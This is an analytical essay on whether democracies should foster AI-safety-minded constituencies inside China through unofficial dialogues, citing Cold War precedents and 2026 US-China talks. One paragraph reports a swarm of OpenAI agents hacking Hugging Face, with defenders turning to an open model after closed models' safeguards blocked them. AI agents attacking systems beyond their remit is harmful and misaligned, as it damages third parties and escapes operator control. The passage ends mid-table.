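# Should democracies cultivate safety-minded constituencies inside rival AI powers?

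## What does it mean to cultivate a safety-minded constituency in a rival state?

A government or foundation in a democracy can pay for its experts to meet experts from a rival state. It can also host conferences, fund joint research and bring scientists together to sign joint statements. When it funds such work on artificial intelligence (AI) with China, one hope is that Chinese participants who worry about dangerous AI will gain influence at home, and that Chinese policy will become more careful as a result. This may not happen, and the meetings can also expose those participants to suspicion or give China something useful.

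A safety-minded constituency here means the people and organisations in a country who want stronger protection against severe AI risks and have some way to press for it. A rival AI power is a state that competes with democracies in advanced AI, which in practice mainly means China. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, is one example of a member of such a constituency. She urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

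Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments, as the American and Chinese delegations did in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 brings together unofficial experts, some of whom have access to their governments, as in the talks on AI between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Pugwash conferences used this format to bring Western and Soviet scientists together from 1957. Track 1.5 mixes outside experts with officials, who often attend in a private capacity. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one such meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026, where people from Chinese agencies, local authorities and think tanks met an American group that included the Asia Society.

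Scientific exchange and joint statements take place alongside the talks. Scientific exchange focuses on the research itself and includes joint papers, visits and shared testing methods. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has proposed such an exchange between the United States and China on how to evaluate the safety of AI systems. In a joint statement, experts from several countries sign a text setting out shared concerns or recommendations. Senior Chinese and Western scientists have done this at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023.

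### Diplomacy, democracy promotion and covert influence

In ordinary diplomacy, officials seek agreement from the people who already decide another country's policy, as when an American official asks Beijing to accept a hotline. Cultivation is an attempt to influence the debate inside the other country before its government has taken a position. It might involve giving a Chinese scientist evidence, contacts or prestige to use later in Beijing. A single conference can serve both purposes, and Track 1.5 conferences, which bring together officials and non-government experts, usually do.

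Democracy promotion tries to change a country's political system. The National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, makes grants to groups abroad that work for free elections and a free press. Cultivating a safety-minded constituency in China doesn't involve trying to change who rules the country. It more or less has to accept this limit, because it depends on people the present leadership is willing to listen to. If it succeeded completely, Chinese AI developers would face stricter rules and the Communist Party would still be in power. Some people in democracies will find that aim modest and sensible, and others will find it uncomfortable.

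Cultivation, as defined here, differs from covert influence in that participants know who is paying and who invited them. By contrast, in the 1950s and 1960s the CIA secretly funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an international network of anti-communist intellectuals, many of whom did not know where the money came from. Many unofficial dialogues keep their conversations private so that people can speak freely, but that alone does not make them covert. A security service may still treat any foreign-funded meeting as an influence operation, whatever the organiser disclosed.

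Many organisers would also reject the word "cultivation". They describe their aim as mutual understanding, and often that is probably a full description. MLex, summarising Chinese state television, gave the agenda in Beijing in August 2026 as political trust, trade, and possible collaboration in AI and other technologies. An organiser who wants to understand China needs to invite a fair sample of Chinese opinion, including people who think the talk of catastrophe is overblown or an American ploy, while one who wants to strengthen a constituency will favour people who already care about the risks and might be heard. After the meeting, the first organiser could be content with a frank disagreement, but the second would want to know whether anybody's position at home had improved.

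### Why another country's safety failures matter

These conversations are mostly about two severe risks, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when someone uses a capable AI model to attack computer networks or build a weapon, such as a biological one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and it expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Loss of control is when an AI system does things that its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop.

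Loss of control became less hypothetical in July 2026, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, connect the incident with growing calls for independent safety evaluations and common global standards. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, the chief executive of Hugging Face told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked it. The team used an open Chinese model instead. The incident fits badly with the view that danger comes only from the rival, because an American system caused the harm and a Chinese one helped to contain it.

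Borders offer little protection against either kind of risk. Anyone who obtains a copy of a model can run it anywhere, and network attacks and pathogens can cross from one continent to another. In an essay that Concordia AI summarised in May 2026, Xiao adds that one state could misread another's malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. A careless Chinese laboratory is therefore a problem for Europeans and Americans even if nobody in it wishes them harm, and careless European and American laboratories are a problem for China.

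This gives democracies a selfish reason to care who wins arguments about AI in Beijing, but it does not show that they should try to affect the outcome. A government could accept this reasoning and still decide to spend the money on its own cyber defences.

The evidence comes mostly from China because the United States and China make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected Chinese foreign policy think tank, argues that only these two countries can bring the rest of the world into an effective system of governance. The evidence from Russia is historical. Soviet and Western scientists met for decades to discuss nuclear weapons, and we know the eventual outcomes, which we don't yet know for any AI dialogue. These cases involve two particular political systems, and lessons from either may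 not apply well elsewhere.

### Official US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Unofficial contact should be judged against what the governments themselves were doing, which for most of this period was very little. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to open government talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva the following May. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that covers Chinese technology policy, called the meeting "dialogue for the sake of dialogue". The two sides agreed only that AI brings opportunities and risks and needs global governance. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

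Geopolitechs also inferred from the make-up of the delegations that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of the US-China relationship, with AI safety second. China's foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania to lead, although its arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance. The newsletter noticed a similar gap among unofficial experts. The Americans wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, while most of the Chinese cared more about their country's right to develop AI.

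Accounts differ on what Geneva achieved. Concordia AI credits it with an agreement later in 2024 on the importance of keeping human control over nuclear weapons, while the Carnegie Endowment judged that it failed to deliver meaningful progress. Biden and Xi announced the one-sentence agreement six months after Geneva, but the timing alone doesn't show whether the earlier meeting contributed to it. The effects of a private workshop will be even harder to trace than those of an official meeting.

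A planned second round never took place, and the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years. After Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took eighteen to begin.

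By then relations had worsened further. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation (training one model on the output of another). China called the charge groundless. Even so, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and Lim and Kok report that the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

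China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but diplomats led the Chinese side then. This time a vice-premier in charge of the economy led it, in talks that also covered tariffs. Chinese safety experts who had spent years getting to know people in the foreign ministry may have found that their contacts no longer ran the talks.

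Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the main results. The two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted that, according to the White House, the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence".

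In public that week, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", Roytburg reported. Xi, standing beside Trump, said that AI should always remain under human control.

Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that an incident channel is attractive because it requires no prior trust, only an admission of shared vulnerability. Lim and Kok also note that such lines have failed before, as in 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that public statements did not cover who would staff the new channel or what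 would follow an alert.

Both sides did seem to have substantive topics in mind for the next session. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account of the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, had already suggested starting by defining what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. Its post, which Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), drew on conversations with people including core participants in US-China Track 2 talks.

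Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of an Asia-Pacific summit. They took different public positions on AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As he described it, the agreement goes well beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024. But this is one participant's description, and AsiaOne quotes no agreed text.

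It remains unconfirmed whether the November session of the dialogue took place. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), the commentator Gilad Abiri still described it on 24 November as scheduled for that month. In AsiaOne's report of his remarks after Shenzhen, Bessent did not mention a session. The leaders are next due to meet in Miami in mid-December.

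### What a verdict needs

Judging the engagement first requires evidence of counterfactual influence, meaning the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the engagement. On 12 May 2026 Xiao called for US-China communication mechanisms for AI incidents, and two days later Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed mutual incident reporting. By the end of September the two governments had agreed on an incident channel. The sequence alone does not show that the experts influenced the agreement. Bessent presented the notification system as an American proposal, a string of real incidents had made the idea fairly obvious, and officials could have arrived at it without reading either scholar.

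It also needs to explain who gets hurt. A Chinese scientist whose foreign ties become a liability suffers harm that the foreign sponsor does not, and may have had little say in how visible those ties became. The sponsor's own country can also lose if the rival gains technical knowledge or an undeserved reputation for responsibility.

The same money and political effort could go to other policies. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, and four days before he spoke, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Governments can also talk to each other directly, as they have now begun to do, or prepare at home for accidents they cannot prevent abroad. A democracy can do several of these at once, but they interfere with one another. Chip restrictions were among China's main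 grievances in Geneva, and a Chinese expert who argues for working with Americans on safety has to persuade colleagues who have read about the latest restrictions.

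## How could outside contact change a rival government's policy?

A private meeting changes policy only if something from it reaches policymakers. That could be a fact their government lacked or an argument that persuades one of their advisers. The meeting might also raise a scientist's standing at home, lead officials to copy a foreign institution, or cause leaders to revise their guess about what the other side intends. Each of these routes needs different conditions and would leave different evidence, and a dialogue that fails through one may still work through another.

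### Facts and arguments

Secrecy in a closed state can keep information from the government's own officials as well as from foreigners. In 1982 the Palme Commission, an international panel of mostly elder statesmen with one Soviet member, published a report on East-West security. When the report came out in Moscow, it gave Soviet readers Western estimates of the military balance in Europe, according to Risse-Kappen's *Ideas do not float freely* (1994). In *Unarmed Forces*, a study based on Russian archives and interviews, Evangelista concludes more broadly that foreign activists, many of them scientists and doctors, were at times crucial in moderating Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

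Outside contact can change policy by giving leaders a fact only if they don't already know it, believe it when they hear it and have no easier way to get it. The last condition is hard to meet in AI, because researchers publish much of their safety work and Chinese scientists can read it. A meeting is useful when participants share what the papers leave out, such as why a laboratory's tests missed a fault. Evidence of a meeting's influence would be a figure or testing method that appears in a later Chinese official document and has no other obvious source.

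Facts rarely settle what to do, so leaders also rely on experts to interpret them. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise and foreign policy, Haas (1992) calls a network of such experts an epistemic community. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Haas argues that politicians turn to these experts under uncertainty, often after a shock has disrupted old habits. The experts can then explain what is happening, what would happen if the government did nothing, and where the country's interests lie. Leaders can also blame them if the policy fails. Even when a leader consults experts only for political cover, they sometimes move the policy in a direction the leader had not planned.

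Shared beliefs are the hardest requirement to meet. Haas warns that when experts split into camps, politics tends to settle the question. AI experts do disagree, especially about loss of control, and the American and Chinese participants whom Geopolitechs described had different main worries. But a network may not need complete agreement. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits an American expert community with a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control, and finds that this community consisted of several factions with common opponents. Chinese and Western scientists might likewise agree on testing whether models can help with biological weapons without resolving their other disagreements.

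Haas says that to show experts changed a policy, researchers should identify the members of the experts' network, establish from early papers and speeches what they believed, follow their contacts with decision-makers, and then test other explanations of the result. Ideally, researchers would also compare countries where the network was active with countries where it was not. Hardly anyone outside the Chinese government has the documents needed to do this for its AI policy, and outsiders can easily misinterpret the material they can read. For example, Soviet civilian experts were at first quite hostile to "nonoffensive defence", a Western European proposal to arrange armies so that they could repel an attack but not launch one. Risse-Kappen reports that their publications became more sympathetic only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Foreigners may have persuaded them, or it may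 have become safe to agree publicly.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research was limited to groups of scientists and single cases. A single case can show how a network influenced policy, but it is weak evidence of how often such networks try and fail.

### Status, imitation and reassurance

A dialogue can give experts status that helps them at home, even if they learn nothing from it. Reform-minded analysts in Moscow's foreign policy institutes used the Palme report, and its international prestige, to press their case with Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. This works only if people at home respect the foreigners involved. If they distrust them, the contact may taint the expert, damaging their standing or safety. If a Chinese scientist cited an international statement in advice to a ministry, that would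 be decent evidence that the status had been useful. A seat on an official committee soon after a conference would be weaker evidence, because conference organisers tend to invite people whose careers are already advancing.

Governments also copy each other's institutions. Haas notes that 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982, and he connects this with newly independent states following Western models. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, may well be another example. Foreign institutes want an equivalent body to talk to, and a government that wants to join their meetings has a reason to create one. The timing and design of the new body could show that officials had copied a foreign one, but not that they had given it any power. To have power, it would need staff, money and some say over the rules that developers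 follow.

Outside contact could reassure leaders that the other side also takes safety seriously. American and Chinese developers might both neglect safety because each expects the other to do so. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, suggest that organisers consider publishing a summary after a meeting, so that people in both countries know that experts on the other side are worried too. This would help if distrust keeps leaders from adopting restraints, but it would do little to change the mind of a leader who simply wants to win. The clearest sign of success would be a government that adopted a restraint and said it did so because it now expected the other to match it.

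Unofficial experts are also unreliable sources on their own government's intentions. An American professor can sincerely tell a Chinese colleague that the United States takes AI risks seriously, and then the president can suggest otherwise in public, as Trump did before the September 2026 summit. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make sure participants understand the limits of each other's influence, so that such episodes do less damage to trust. Frank contact could also make restraint less likely if people learn from it that the other side does intend to race.

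### Which factions have to agree

It matters a good deal whom a dialogue affects. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with both foreign counterparts and groups at home, and the same agreement has to satisfy both. A government's win-set is the set of agreements that would gain enough support at home, and two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

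Putnam uses "ratification" for any process, formal or informal, by which groups at home endorse or block a deal, so his theory also covers states without free elections. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special say over whether the country accepted the London Naval Treaty. Ministries, security services and large companies could play a similar role in China.

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating over compulsory safety tests for advanced models, and possible deals range from 0 (no tests) to 10 (foreign inspectors in every laboratory). Three Chinese factions share 100 points of influence. A deal needs support from factions with at least 60 points in total, and each faction accepts any deal up to its own limit on the scale.

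| Faction | Influence | Limit before the dialogue | Limit after the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agencies | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Industry ministries | 35 | 4 | 6 |
| Science advisers | 25 | 8 | 8 |

Before the dialogue, the industry ministries and the science advisers both accept anything up to 4, and together they have exactly 60 points, which is enough to approve a deal. Above 4, only the science advisers still agree, and their 25 points are not enough. China's win-set therefore runs from 0 to 4. If Washington will accept nothing below 5, no deal is possible. A series of meetings then convinces the industry ministries that tests cost less than they feared, and their limit rises to 6. The same 60 points now support anything up to 6, so any deal between 5 and 6 would pass in both capitals.

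The same change of mind can also achieve nothing. If a deal needs 70 points, industry and science fall short with or without the dialogue, so nothing above the security agencies' limit of 2 can pass. If Washington insists on at least 7, China's win-set grows but still doesn't reach that level. Raising the science advisers' limit from 8 to 10 instead would not have changed the win-set, because they were never the obstacle. This is a problem for organisers, since the people who already worry about AI are the easiest to invite.

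A leader can also refuse a deal that everyone else would accept. Putnam's example is Woodrow Wilson, who rejected the reservations that would probably have got the Treaty of Versailles through the US Senate. Contact can also shrink the win-set. If foreign pressure offended the industry ministries and their limit fell from 4 to 1, nothing above 2 would pass.

A larger win-set, the range of agreements that would be accepted at home, weakens a country's bargaining position because its negotiators can less credibly refuse concessions by saying their colleagues would reject them. Chinese officials might therefore resent a dialogue that made the industry ministries more willing to compromise, even if they had no objection to safety tests.

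International pressure can change which side wins a policy dispute inside a country, an effect Putnam calls "reverberation". His main case is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free domestic oil prices. In each country an outnumbered faction already wanted the policy, and Putnam argues that these factions would very probably have lost without the demand from abroad. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant and let others push him into it.

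Conditions at Bonn were more favorable to outside influence than they are in AI dialogues. The governments there were allies bargaining over economics, and they could trade concessions, which Track 2 participants cannot do. Putnam expects this sort of persuasion to work better between countries with close relations, and a backlash to be more likely when people see the source of pressure as an adversary.

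His account of Italy in 1977 is closer to cultivation. The International Monetary Fund wanted austerity, but unions and left-wing parties objected. The Fund's negotiator met them and reworked the proposal around long-term investment and recovery, without dropping the short-term demands. The Communists supported it until a quarrel between the party's moderates and hardliners ended that support. The negotiator had at least met the people who could block the deal. Governments often don't know who those people are, and most of the Bonn negotiators misjudged each other's domestic politics. Identifying them may be one of the more useful things unofficial contact can do.

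### Evangelista's paradox of state strength

Risse-Kappen argues that outsiders who want to influence a state need access to its political system and partners there who can build a winning coalition. How hard each is to get depends on what he calls domestic structure: a country's political institutions, its society, the links between them, and its political culture. He tests this on "common security", the idea that neither side in the Cold War could be safe unless the other felt safe too.

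Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, brought the idea of mutual security to the Palme Commission. The commission's Soviet member, Georgy Arbatov, headed a Moscow institute that studied the United States and Canada, and later joined Gorbachev's inner circle of foreign policy advisers. In February 1986, less than four years after the commission's report, Gorbachev told a party congress that security between the superpowers "can only be mutual". The same idea took about ten years to affect policy in West Germany, where parties, churches and trade unions all had to accept it. In Washington it remained a minority view, although American arms controllers could easily get a hearing in Congress.

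The Soviet Union moved faster because fewer people had to agree. But Risse-Kappen finds that the same exchanges had almost no effect on Soviet foreign policy before Gorbachev. Foreigners also deserve only part of the credit for what followed, because Soviet scholars had already helped persuade Gorbachev to stop seeing world politics purely in terms of class, and Western contacts seem to have mattered little to those scholars. In Risse-Kappen's account, the foreigners supplied a specific security policy to a leader who already wanted a new one. Gorbachev did say that his views were "close or identical" to those of European Social Democrats, though he was courting them at the time. Risse-Kappen admits that his evidence about decision-making is not strong enough for a firm causal claim.

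Outsiders were able to influence Soviet security policy, even though theorists in the 1970s had expected them to have most influence in democracies and on less sensitive subjects, as Evangelista recalls in *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995). Evangelista explains why in *The paradox of state strength* (1995). A centralised state offers outsiders few entry points, but once an idea reaches the leader, he can turn it into policy without winning over a parliament or the public.

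As the Soviet system opened up after 1989, foreign disarmament campaigners could promote their ideas more freely but became less effective at getting them carried out. They had more people to talk to, but each of those people had less power to put the ideas into practice. The opening also improved the prospects for alliances between American and Russian opponents of disarmament.

A centralised state can also drop an idea quickly. If a policy exists because one leader liked it, few others have a stake in defending it, and he or his successor can abandon it with as little consultation as he needed to adopt it. Risse-Kappen expects an idea to move slowly but last longer where it has to win over parties and interest groups, as in West Germany. Even a determined leader needs people to carry out his orders. Shevardnadze later wrote that directives from above work only when a community shares the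 centre's interests or obeys it out of fear.

The paradox makes it hard for funders of dialogues with China to recognise failure. Years may pass without a visible result because the meetings are useless, or because the participants are waiting for a leader who will listen. Sponsors could use the second explanation to excuse almost any disappointment, but they can at least check whether the participants still hold influential posts and whether they repeat the ideas at home.

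### What research on Track 2 says about transfer

Scholars of unofficial diplomacy call the movement of ideas from a dialogue into official policy "transfer". Ronald Fisher, a social psychologist, collected cases in *Paving the Way* (2005) in which unofficial workshops seemed to have helped official peacemaking. In a 2009 article, Esra Çuhadar compared Israeli-Palestinian dialogues about water with others about Jerusalem, and distinguished effects on the process of official negotiation from effects on its outcome. A dialogue about AI might help the process by giving American and Chinese officials a common definition of a serious incident, without changing what either government is willing to promise.

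Dalia Dassa Kaye studied dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia in *Talking to the Enemy* (2007). She describes a sequence in which participants come to see a problem differently, spread their new ideas at home, and eventually get some of those ideas into official policy. The dialogues changed participants more readily than they changed governments. This is roughly what one would expect from the win-set example if organisers mostly reach people without the deciding votes.

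The effect of outside contact depends heavily on who takes part. Peter Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), allows that Track 2 participants may have links with their governments, provided that others understand them to be speaking for themselves. Such links help ideas reach government but discourage free thinking. An adviser who sees a minister every week can pass on an idea but will hesitate to explore one that the ministry dislikes, while a retired professor can speculate freely but may have no one in government to tell. Inviting both partly solves the problem, since the professor can raise ideas that the adviser cannot, and the adviser can still report them to the minister.

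Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections, on average, than American ones. That may limit what they can say and should affect how others interpret it. Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences were in a similar position.

Critics take this worry further. An authoritarian government decides who attends, so the foreigners may think they are strengthening an independent constituency when they are meeting a delegation with instructions. The critics are right that the government controls who attends, at least in the Soviet case. In January 1960 the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee to propose a delegation to a Pugwash meeting in Geneva, and the matter went to the party Secretariat the next month, according to archive documents that Evangelista cites.

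Defenders of engagement reply that a government listens to the people it selects. Arbatov could hardly have sat on the Palme Commission against the party's wishes, and his standing with the party later let him put the commission's ideas before Gorbachev. A dissident would have been freer to agree with Bahr but could not have reached the general secretary.

The reply is right about access, but access is useful only if the insider takes some of the argument home. A participant also has access if he arrives with the official position, defends it for two days and then reports on the foreigners. During the meeting, the two kinds of participant can look much the same. Better evidence of influence would be a participant who later makes the uncomfortable part of the argument in Chinese, to colleagues who would rather not hear it.

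## Who in China worries about advanced AI, and how much power do they have?

Early in 2026, the Communist Party's main newspaper published a Chinese-language interview about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (People's Daily, 2026). Zeng said it was better to slow down a little and get safety right than to rush and put humanity in extreme danger. He doubted that human feedback, the usual way of giving today's models values, would work on such a system. He also wanted an international body with real power to coordinate AI governance.

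Zeng made this argument in Chinese to a home audience, which is more telling than a speech in London, but it was only partly uncomfortable for them. When the interviewer said that some developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor, Zeng replied that developed countries with advanced technology had a particular duty not to build superintelligence blindly. He also praised China's proposals for global governance. A Chinese official could agree with all of this and see no reason for a Chinese laboratory to change its plans. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts in English for foreign readers, under the heading "Better slow than sorry" and with a note that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's.

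### Four experts and their access to government

Zeng is one of four people profiled in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews. He sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy, and he directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety. He has been blunter abroad, telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the race for superintelligence.

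Andrew Yao has the most prestige of the four. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. Many founders of Chinese AI companies studied in the undergraduate class at Tsinghua University that is named after him. He helps convene the IDAIS meetings, but he has also warned about AI inside China. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and added, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Many foreigners attend that conference, so his warning there is weaker evidence of what he tells domestic audiences than a warning at a closed seminar for officials would be.

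Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, he chaired the expert body under the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI, including a call to keep it under human control at all times. In 2024 he co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control. His recent writing for the Party is milder, at least in its framing. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026) appeared in August on the theory page of *People's Daily*, and it begins from Xi Jinping's description of China as a responsible major country. Xue's co-author works at a research centre for Xi Jinping Thought. Experts who want officials in Beijing to listen probably have to write this way, but it makes Xue's own priorities harder to judge.

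Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, has the strongest diplomatic connections. She leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which reports 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019 (Tsinghua CISS, 2026). In 2019 she also led work on principles under which AI should be safe and controllable. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, her old ministry relies heavily on outside experts for its AI policy. Xue is the founding dean of one of the institutes it relies on, and Fu is the honorary dean. But the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that run domestic AI policy, so Fu's connections there may give her little influence over that policy.

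Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI give the community some technical depth. In July 2025 they published a framework for managing severe AI risks, which uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers that developers must not accept. The laboratory, under its director Zhou Bowen, also promotes what it calls the AI-45° Law, the principle that safety should improve in step with capability. The Asia Society considers Concordia the most active Track 2 link between the Chinese and Western safety communities. A Concordia employee, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio. Concordia can bring people together and supply them with research, but it has no authority over developers or ministries.

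The community also publicises its foreign contacts at home. Yao and Zhang Yaqin, another senior Tsinghua scientist, went to London in April 2026 for an IDAIS meeting on AI-driven attacks. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, then reported the meeting in Chinese on a university website, in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society"). The scientists and their institute probably would not publicise these ties if they thought them shameful or dangerous.

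### The institutions with authority over AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can keep a public chatbot off the market, a power that all these experts lack. Developers must file their chatbots with it before launch. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, a standard released in March 2025 requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated every month, to cover 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values" are at the top of the list. One set of sample questions, sold as a companion to the standard, treats the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

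Zhipu AI shows that a company can work with both ideas of safety. It was the only Chinese firm among the original signatories of the international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, and it often sends people to safety meetings abroad. When China Media Project asked a Zhipu model about the democratisation of Taiwan, it replied that no such process existed.

The CAC pays some attention to the dangers that worry Yao and Zeng. Under its guidance, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a governance framework in September 2025 that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of severe AI risks. But the framework is only guidance, whereas a company can't sell its product without clearing the filing system.

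Other powerful bodies have different concerns:

| Body | Main interest in AI |
|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security | Espionage, cyberattacks and threats to Party rule |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, investment and computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial growth and technical standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and ethics review |
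| People's Liberation Army | Military use |

The planning commission and the industry ministry are carrying out AI+, a national programme to spread AI through the economy. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Local officials want to show progress too. A safety test that delayed a product would make several institutions miss their targets, even if none of them opposed safety in principle.

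China's public military doctrine contains little sign of a constituency for restraint, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026). This newsletter essay comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that works on technological competition with China. The army made "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout warfare, a formal objective in 2019, and it has its own groups that watch commercial laboratories for useful breakthroughs. Scott Bessent reported that Xi agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in major military operations. If he did, that suggests some restraint at the top, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese officers want.

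Companies know most about their own models. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks but does not publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how good the tests are. SCSP thinks Chinese developers worry more about breaking the rules on political content than about catastrophe, because a violation could threaten their business much sooner. Some are also openly ambitious about recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build better AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

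The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" between the people who understand advanced models and the people who can regulate them. It finds the same gap in Washington, where the government's main model-testing centre cannot block a release. In China, the gap matters when choosing whom to approach. The Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the leadership quickly, because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on both the Party commission above the CAC and the national security commission. A Chinese scientist who convinced the CAC that loss of control was urgent could achieve more than one who convinced the whole foreign ministry.

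### Control against speed

SCSP argues that China's dominant AI debate is about political control versus speed. Americans tend to debate safety versus speed, or how fast laboratories should build more capable models when nobody is sure how to control them. Chinese leaders want AI to spread quickly through the economy, but they worry that it will weaken the Party's hold on information, data and social order. On SCSP's reading, the CAC and the Ministry of State Security lean towards control, while the planning commission and the industry ministry lean towards speed. The division is rough, since the industry ministry helped write the rules on labelling AI content.

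SCSP's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026. Chen listed six kinds of risk, which a Chinese summary on the financial site JRJ (2026) sets out in his order:

| Risk | Chen's examples |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces spreading deepfakes, rumours and automated propaganda |
| Cyberattacks | American models that make it cheap to find flaws and build attacks |
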